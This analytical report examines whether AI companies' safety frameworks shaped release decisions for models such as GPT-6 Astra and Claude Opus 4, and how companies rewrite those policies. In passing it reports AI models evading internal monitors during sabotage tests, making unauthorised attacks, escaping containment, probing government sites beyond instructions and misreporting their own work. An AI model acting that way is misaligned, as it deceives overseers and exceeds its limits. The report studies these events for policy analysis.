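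OpenAI's decision to hold back the largest training run is harder to attribute to the framework. The framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and the run was meant for future versions of Astra. But OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend, and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Managers therefore seem to have done more than the framework required, perhaps because of the attack.

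The framework may have restricted OpenAI less than its text suggested. Forlini said it committed OpenAI to pause development once a model became Critical, so that the company could work out further protections. But some Astra training and evaluation continued where it met the new controls. OpenAI treated the commitment as a ban on unprotected work, which disrupted its work much less than stopping altogether would have.

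The framework also left OpenAI to decide when the safeguards were good enough, and it did so within four weeks of its first warning. Some of its evidence was encouraging, as Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI also disclosed in the system card that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Astra had made unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The framework probably caused some of the monitoring and part of the delay, but it gave no one outside OpenAI a chance to disagree with the decision to release.

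### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave two reasons in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

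OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was costly. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that it came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's leaders acted on safety concerns that its own researchers had raised during internal testing, so the decision is good evidence that testing can stop a release.

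The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that a written policy can change a release decision. In a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI did not publicly tie that bar to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved. After the July attack, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that could block a model's internal use, so a similar written standard may well have governed the release. If so, outsiders don't know what it required or whether managers had any choice.

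Other motives explain this decision fairly well. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, and business customers would have found out. OpenAI was also under fresh scrutiny. A few days earlier it had paused training for the second time in three months, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI set that condition at the time and did not attribute it to an existing threshold.

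OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Outside testing led to a small change in that release. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received early access on 26 October. It found that one variant, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had always refused them, so the update strengthened a second layer of protection, and the finding probably did not decide whether OpenAI released the model.

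OpenAI had also cited safety in July 2025, when it postponed for the second time a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company needed time for "additional safety tests". A company can't recall weights once people have copied them, so it has a strong reason to be careful even without a policy.

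### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 meets the test better than any of OpenAI's decisions, although the effect was narrower. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule the ability out, as it had for its earlier models.

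The safeguards included filters that check conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter protection of the model's weights against theft. An earlier research version of the filters had added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model. No law required the safeguards, and Anthropic cited its policy at the time as the reason for them.

On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its older and weaker standard. Both models faced the same competitors, press and government, so none of these explains why Anthropic protected only one of them so heavily. The policy had specified in advance where to draw the line and what to do with models beyond it, though Sonnet 4 was also less dangerous, and a careful company might have drawn a similar line without a written rule.

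The policy did not stop the release of Opus 4, and there is no public evidence that it delayed the release. Anthropic had also narrowed the security part of the standard about a week earlier, which made the standard easier to meet. The case shows that a policy can determine which safeguards a model has at release, but it provides little evidence about whether a policy would hold back a model whose safeguards were not ready.

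A company can be much more cautious than its policy requires, as Anthropic was with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced that it would not offer the model to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

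The most restrictive release in this group therefore can't be credited to a safety framework, because no rule required it. Anthropic's leaders may simply have considered a public release irresponsible, though the policy may have helped to form that attitude over the years. Limited computing capacity may also explain the restriction. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Anthropic priced it at five times the rate for its best public model, so the company might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted it. But limited capacity doesn't explain why Anthropic chose partners who maintain critical software over the customers who would pay most. In June it released a safer version more widely, and its head of product management for research told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

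The Mythos Preview case also weakens the other cases as evidence that safety policies change release decisions. If Anthropic withheld a dangerous hacking model when no rule required it, OpenAI might also have restricted Astra's cyber functions without a rule. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted the resemblance between the two releases. By September, OpenAI had a competitor's example to follow as well as its own framework.

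### Releases that went ahead regardless

The earliest known failure to follow a release procedure involved GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had approved it, although waiting for approval would have meant only a short delay. No one outside the two companies found out for well over a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that they had used GPT-4, and later confirmed that some had, without prior review.

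OpenAI ran the required tests on GPT-4o in May 2024, but in a hurry. Employees told *The Washington Post* that the safety team had about a week for them, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. One employee said that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Preparedness Framework was then a few months old and still a trial version.

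This is weaker evidence against the policy than the test in India, because the tests may have been adequate and a longer schedule might have produced the same result. But it is hard to claim that the results decided the launch date if the company had already planned the party. To delay the launch after a bad result, the company would have had to go back on a public commitment, and the team knew that when it began testing.

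In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it had usually published with its models. A spokesperson explained that the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The explanation is defensible if the model could do nothing dangerous that earlier ones couldn't. But OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier models, and without a report outsiders had less evidence to check that decision against.

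More recent cases have raised similar questions of scope. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses more computing power on each answer. Critics have also accused OpenAI of failing to apply its framework's safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a dispute that also concerns California law.

All these failures involve OpenAI, but that doesn't show that it is the least careful developer. It has released many models, journalists follow it closely, and its former employees have been unusually willing to talk. A company with no published framework would not appear on such a list even if it did no testing, because it would have no framework to breach.

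### Scoring companies against their promises

Individual cases can't show how often companies keep their promises, so some researchers have tried to score this systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models can do. The researchers broke each promise into specific criteria and checked whether the companies' public disclosures met them.

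OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since it may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The scores therefore measure how well companies document their promises more than how well they keep them, and OpenAI's lead is compatible with the hurried testing of GPT-4o. The scores also cover pledges to a government, most of which had no direct bearing on whether to release a particular model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades what the documents contain, not what companies did afterwards. No known scorecard records, for every release covered by a safety framework, whether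 the company met each condition.

### Other explanations for caution

Concern for reputation is the most serious rival explanation for the events of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's models had just attacked other companies. Releasing a model with stronger hacking abilities a few weeks later without visible precautions would have looked reckless. Concern for reputation could even explain the expensive internal monitoring, since OpenAI publicised it.

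Some people suspect the opposite motive, that companies exaggerate danger to make their products sound powerful. Jackson doubted this explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Many researchers were also sincerely worried. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported "real concern" inside the labs after they learned that the problem was more widespread than it first appeared. That worry, rather than the policy, could explain the delay, because worried researchers may press for one whatever the rules require.

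A comparison with Anthropic gives some support to the view that OpenAI's framework mattered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Anthropic had given up its unconditional pause commitment in February, whereas OpenAI's framework still restricted developing a Critical model. In August OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

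One would expect this pattern if written commitments affect decisions, but it comes from only two companies, and OpenAI's incident was more notorious. A single belief may also explain both Anthropic's policy and its conduct. According to its revised policy, the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. Leaders who believe this would decline to pause even if they had not changed the policy.

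AI companies faced government pressure, but not all of it favoured delay. Members of Congress introduced a bill in July that would require companies to be able to shut down their models, and the White House was designing a process for evaluating models before release. But a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans for Astra, and in September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. The meeting may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision.

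Legal exposure is harder to separate from the policy. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so OpenAI risked a penalty if it ignored its own rules for a Critical model. Such risks are real, since California has sued OpenAI. Even if managers followed the framework because they feared the law, the framework still determined what they had to do. SB 53 can't explain the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, which were in place before California passed the law.

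A shortage of computing power explains how OpenAI released Astra less well than it explains the release of Mythos Preview. OpenAI did start with a limited set of organisations, as a company short of computing power might. But it expected to reach all its paying users within days, and it used scarce computing power for monitoring, including monitoring how customers used the model with tools. A company worried mainly about capacity would be unlikely to add that extra demand.

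### Decisions that nobody announces

Most of what is known about the cautious decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI chose what to publish about Astra, and it reported the delay only as "a certain number of weeks". The failures became public mostly through former employees and journalists. The public record therefore leaves out many decisions of both kinds, and there is no reason to expect that it leaves out equal numbers of each.

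A company that prefers to announce good news will appear to follow its safety policy more often than it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy calls for something inconvenient on 40 occasions. The company complies on 10 of them and announces 8. It finds a way around the policy on the other 30, and outsiders learn of 3. The public then knows of 11 occasions, and the company complied on 8 of those, or 73%, although its true compliance rate is 25%.

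The record can also make policies look weaker than they are. When a team fixes a failed test and launches three days late, the delay usually goes unreported. A manager may drop a plan for a dangerous product early because the framework would make it too expensive to release, leaving no model for outsiders to ask about. People who leave a company in anger are also more likely to describe its failures than its routine compliance.

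Companies don't always disclose even serious incidents promptly. Jackson reported that after OpenAI's agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, the company seemingly took weeks to tell officials. That delay suggests that a skipped evaluation that harmed nobody could easily stay private permanently.

The most useful missing evidence about Astra is its planned launch date as of early August, before the worrying test results arrived. Comparing that date with 3 September would show how long the full delay was. The recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would help show how much of that delay the framework caused, especially if managers had wanted to launch sooner and the group had cited the framework in opposing them. Later cases would be easier to judge if a company gave an outside reviewer its intended release date and access plan before it began testing for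 dangerous abilities.

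## How companies reinterpret and rewrite their own policies

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own, each when one of its models was close to a capability threshold. How much a policy binds a company depends largely on who can amend it, because a promise that the company can cancel on its own restrains it only to the extent that cancelling would hurt it.

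### The commitment problem

Suppose a company has promised to pause if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. A model then becomes dangerous, and the safeguards need three more months. Using invented figures, pausing would cost the company $600 million in lost sales and lost ground to competitors. Changing the rule would cost it $200 million, because some customers and job candidates would stop trusting it. Its leaders also care about safety for its own sake, and would give up $150 million to avoid the danger even without the promise. Pausing would cost more than the $350 million total of the other two sums, so the leaders change the rule and release the model.

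If the pause cost only $300 million, the promise would change the decision. The leaders value the extra safety at $150 million, so they would go ahead if they had made no promise. Because they made one, going ahead would also cost them $200 million in trust, so they would pause. In general, let *P* be the cost of pausing, *S* the value the leaders place on the extra safety, and *R* the cost of changing the rule. The promise changes the decision only when *P* is between *S* and *S* + *R*, here $150 million and $350 million. Below that range the company would pause anyway, and above it the company rewrites the rule.

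A company probably loses more by pausing just when its promise to pause begins to matter, since a more capable model brings in more revenue and close rivals gain more from each month of delay. Changing the rule may also draw less criticism by then, because the first company to drop a commitment is criticized most and later companies can cite that precedent.

Outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed Anthropic's new policy for GovAI, had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. A pause promise is partly meant to persuade rivals that they can slow down too without falling behind, and it can't do that if they don't believe it.

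A company can make its promise more credible by giving someone else power over amendments. Anthropic does this only weakly, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust can object to a change but can't block it. The 2025 version of the policy required Anthropic to update the public text before a change took effect, but the current version lets it publish the new text on the day it takes effect, which can leave critics no time to object beforehand.

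### The pause commitment and its exceptions

The pause commitment in the first version of Anthropic's policy covered training and release. Anthropic (2023) expected the requirements for its next safety level to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Anthropic's statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that the company was adopting it unilaterally.

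This commitment had an exception from the beginning, although people often describe it as unconditional. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI could help with the defence.

The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. It now applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it might lower its requirements. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level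 of risk and press the US government for regulation. These terms all appeared in a footnote. GovAI's reviewers say that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the policy was a binding commitment and did not correct people who understood it that way.

Other parts of the policy loosened before 2026. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level of danger before it trained models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and two months later it applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the first time. By then the policy also allowed several steps short of a pause. If the required safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only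 if those measures failed, which it expected to happen rarely.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new text separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic still commits to the Level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding protections, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, are now only recommendations for the industry. The previous version required at least that level of security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

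| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures; if they fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general duty to pause; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| **Effect of rivals' conduct** | May loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency" | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | The strongest safeguards depend on what rivals do |
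| **Main public account of risk** | Reports on a model's abilities | Reports on abilities and on safeguards | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Risk Reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic has committed to saying when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small compared with that of rival models. GovAI's reviewers knew of no other developer that explained such decisions in a structured way.

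The Roadmap's goals have target dates. Anthropic publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that one goal was to build an internal method for getting past the company's own filters that was at least as good as all its outside bug hunters together. The deadline was 1 January 2027 and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success, but it reported finishing on 6 October 2026. This is some evidence that the approach works, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

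The timing of the rewrite deserves some suspicion, because Anthropic removed a duty just as it was losing the ability to show that the duty did not apply. The old policy required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. The change did not spare Anthropic the work, since it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

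### Anthropic's argument and the objections

Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that the danger to the world depends on all developers together, so no company can keep it low alone. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether it justifies a lower standard for a company's own models. In 2023 Anthropic thought it did not. A footnote in its first policy allowed the company to relax protections if, for example, defences against biological attack improved, but not because other developers' models were dangerous too, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

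Simple arithmetic supports the footnote. Suppose five developers each contribute a fifth of the total risk. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave 80% of it in place. If all five treat that as a reason to carry on, all of the risk remains. In response, Anthropic says it will hold itself to a higher standard when others do, and be open about its reasoning when they don't. If it relies on the argument that rivals pose much of the risk anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation.

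The next claim is that a company which pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead and loses its influence over safety. This assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which outsiders can't easily check, and that the pause would last long enough to matter. Anthropic concedes the situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 suggests a company can survive a short pause, but the effects of a year-long one, which the hardest safeguards might require, could be very different.

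Some of those safeguards may be impossible to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of its five security levels, intended to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, makes the same point and, in GovAI's summary, emphasises how much effort even the Level 3 protections took. Under the old policy, a requirement that nobody could meet would have meant an indefinite pause. Anthropic regards that as a flaw, but a pause commitment is mainly useful when safeguards are unachievable, because a company that can install them has no need to pause.

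GovAI's reviewers also think that an actual pause would have had value as a signal, because it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to accept a real loss. That might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptably high and then justifies deployment is unlikely to have the same effect. The reviewers add that if the core problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. Karnofsky replies that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". That explains why Anthropic did not want to wait for a law, but it doesn't show that the company had done what it could to get one. The objection has lost some force since November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include outside audits and limits on how fast AI may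 improve itself.

Other critics doubt that staying in the lead makes anyone safer. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading company can raise other companies' standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If this influence is as strong as Amodei believes, it should also be able to lower standards. GovAI's reviewers worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken their own pause commitments without adding anything like a Risk Report.

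Finally, some argue that a company is less likely to admit it has reached a threshold if doing so would trigger burdensome requirements, such as a long pause. Managers would have a reason to keep finding the evidence unclear, and the public would get a misleading picture of the danger. The evidence often is unclear. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is low, while slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have appeared.

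Anthropic acted against this incentive in May 2025, when it applied the Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. But those safeguards were manageable, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have been as cautious if the next step had been to stop training.

Version 3.0 reduces this incentive but does not remove it. Anthropic's strongest remaining duties, including outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, apply only to a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic decides when it has one. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic redefined this trigger for its own duties, clarifying that the second condition is not met if progress is merely steady, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic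 said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

GovAI's reviewers were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more favourable. They compare three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. Anthropic could also have kept the commitment and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide when the exception applied. This would have addressed the worry about reckless rivals without leaving the decision to the managers who wanted to proceed.

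### What remains of the pause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. It commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match those measures before going on.

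Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic fears this case most, and it is perhaps the most likely. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It further promises to try to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at similar cost, but this does not necessarily require a delay.

Anthropic can still pause without a rule, and has done so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In terms of the worked example, its leaders seem to value safety enough to bear some costs without a general promise to pause. The decision is also consistent with their argument, because a company can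 keep developing models while holding back releases. Amodei still calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable". Customers and critics can't hold Anthropic to a voluntary pause, and a change of leadership or a bad financial quarter could end it.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and its rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical commentary, describes this as a clause that lets the company weaken its standards if a rival releases first. But to make an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its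 safeguards more protective than the rival's.

That last condition makes the clause stricter than the footnote in Anthropic's second version, which set no minimum. The minimum is still weak, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could give up most of its own and remain more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then measure itself against OpenAI's new level. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

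In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, as Constantin reported. Less than two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Astra might be Critical. When a company rewrites its rules while a model is close to the highest threshold, it invites suspicion that it wants easier rules.

But OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring that month, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The company had not been running this monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The old framework had not prevented that mistake, so there was a good case for changing it.

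In the meantime, OpenAI left the old thresholds in place, and it used the existing framework's definition when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explains how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment before internal use and guards against misuse after release. An explanation of current practice is less binding than a framework, because it need not specify what the company will do if a safeguard fails. The rewrite should therefore be judged by whether it keeps definite thresholds, whether it still requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and whether it keeps, changes or drops the competitor clause.

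OpenAI now shares much of Anthropic's diagnosis. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for slowing development where necessary, through collective action by the leading companies and government measures that change their incentives. If both companies mean this, each would benefit from a rule that neither could cancel alone.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's case shows that a company can also drop a promise that is specific and popular. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

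In February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, the company promised human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and saying that democracies should lead. Their argument resembles Anthropic's argument about careless rivals, but it is about countries instead of companies.

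An employee could have used Google's old list of prohibited uses to object to a weapons contract without having to show that the contract was harmful. Under the new principles, they would have to argue that Google had weighed the matter badly, which is much harder to prove. The pledge had some value, since it lasted more than six years. But Google made it when its staff were in open revolt and the military market for AI was small, and withdrew it after that market had grown.

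### Amendment, reinterpretation and silence

Version 3.0 and Google's new principles are open amendments, meaning that the company publishes the new rule and anyone can compare it with the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section listing the changes to the policy since the previous report. Critics of an open amendment can see what changed and put pressure on the company over it.

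A company reinterprets a policy when it changes what the policy requires without changing the text. Some reinterpretation is unavoidable because nobody can foresee every case. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolve any unintentional ambiguity, and the company aimed to clarify the text in the next update. It is more reasonable to be suspicious when a company discovers the ambiguity only after a release, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. An interpretation is better evidence of good faith if the company announced it before needing it.

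In silent non-compliance, a company breaks its own rules without changing their wording or accepted meaning. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India went unnoticed for more than a year. Some breaches are minor. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had also changed its autonomy tests without first amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required. It judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. In the same update it extended the deadline for evaluations from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. A critic could say that Anthropic missed a deadline and then extended it, though the missed deadline is known only because Anthropic disclosed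 it.

The worked example helps explain why companies may avoid changing their rules openly. Changing the rule publicly would cost the company $200 million. Suppose a strained reading of the rule would cost only $50 million, because few people would follow the dispute, and exposure of a silent breach would cost $900 million. If leaders see a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the expected cost of the breach is $90 million. Both the strained reading and the silent breach are then cheaper than an honest amendment, and harsher criticism of amendments would make them look cheaper still by comparison. Critics could avoid this effect by no longer objecting to amendments, but that would remove most of what makes the promise binding. Raising the chance of exposure is a better remedy. If it were one in two, the silent breach would have an expected cost of $450 million, more than the cost of changing the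 rule publicly.

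## When an internal policy counts as a contract

Anyone who wants to hold an AI company to its safety framework has good reason to argue that the framework is part of a contract, because the company would then normally need the other party's consent to change it. American employees have made the same argument about staff handbooks for decades, and some have won.

US courts look for four things in a contract. One party makes an offer, a promise that becomes binding if the other party accepts it. The other party accepts, either in words or by doing what the offer asks. Each side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether somebody broke them. Nobody has to sign a document. If the parties' conduct shows that they had a deal, courts call it an implied-in-fact contract.

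A published policy fits this pattern badly. The company announces what it intends to do, asks readers for nothing in return and keeps the power to change the policy. Staff handbooks have the same features, yet courts have sometimes held that they create contracts.

### Staff handbooks

Most of the handbook cases are about dismissal. *Job Security for the At Will Employee*, a law review note, quotes the traditional rule that an employer could dismiss someone "for good cause, for no cause, or even for cause morally wrong". Employees who wanted to escape that rule had to find a promise of better treatment, and the most likely place to find one was the company's own handbook.

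The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Toussaint v Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980) that a promise to dismiss only for cause could become part of a contract through "an employee's legitimate expectations grounded in an employer's policy statements". An employee therefore did not need to have bargained over the policy. According to the decision, Blue Cross gave Charles Toussaint a supervisors' manual and a pamphlet of guidelines the day it hired him in 1967, and these covered the grounds and procedures for dismissal. Blue Cross told him to resign in 1972. A jury awarded him $73,000, but an appeals court overturned the award, as the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society's *Employee Rights and Wrongful Discharge* recounts. The Michigan Supreme Court then ruled in his favor.

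The court reasoned that the employer had received something in return for its promise. Policies on dismissal tend to produce an orderly, cooperative and loyal workforce, as the State Bar of Michigan explains in its account of a later case, *Rood v. General Dynamics*. *Rood* also required a policy statement to be clear and definite enough to create an expectation that the employer will follow it.

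New Jersey followed with the case of Richard Woolley, an engineer who joined the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in November 1969 without a written contract and received the personnel manual about a month later. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Unilateral Contract and At-Will Employment* (2016), an edited text of the case, notes that five of the manual's eight pages dealt with termination. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an implied promise in such a manual could bind the company unless the manual contained a clear and prominent disclaimer. Riker Danzig's *Employee Handbooks May Be Implied Contracts*, a law firm's note, adds that the provisions must be comprehensive and the company must have distributed the handbook widely, though not necessarily to the employee who sues.

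The exception for disclaimers matters a great deal in practice. Under the New Jersey Courts' jury instructions, a disclaimer must be conspicuous and must tell employees that the company can dismiss them at will. A company can meet both requirements with a paragraph in bold type on the first page. The same question can arise over documents other than handbooks. After a New Jersey appeals court examined one company's code of conduct, Del Rossi urged employers in *Check Your Employment At-Will Disclaimers* to check their codes as well as their handbooks.

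### Guz, Asmus and California law

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's version of these rules matters most. Two court decisions from 2000 set out that version, making it fairly easy for a written policy to become part of an employment contract and for the employer to remove it later.

John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for more than 20 years when it closed his six-person unit and laid him off. In its termination policy, Bechtel stated that employees had no agreements "guaranteeing continuous service", but it also set out procedures, such as warning people about poor performance and giving them a chance to improve before dismissing them. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the disclaimer was evidence of what the parties had agreed but was not decisive, so a jury could still find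 that the specific procedures had become contract terms.

The judges took the same view of Bechtel's layoff guidelines, although the company had given them mainly to supervisors. The guidelines were long and detailed, a cover letter suggested that they were corporate policy, and some employees knew about them and had seen the company follow them. By the same reasoning, an AI company's internal release procedure could have some contractual force even if it isn't public or addressed to all staff.

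Guz still lost his main argument, because nothing in the documents limited Bechtel's freedom to close a unit. The California Supreme Court would enforce specific procedures but would not read them together as a general promise of fair treatment. A senior executive's testimony that Bechtel dismissed people only for good reason or for lack of work was not enough either, because there was no evidence that employees knew of such a practice.

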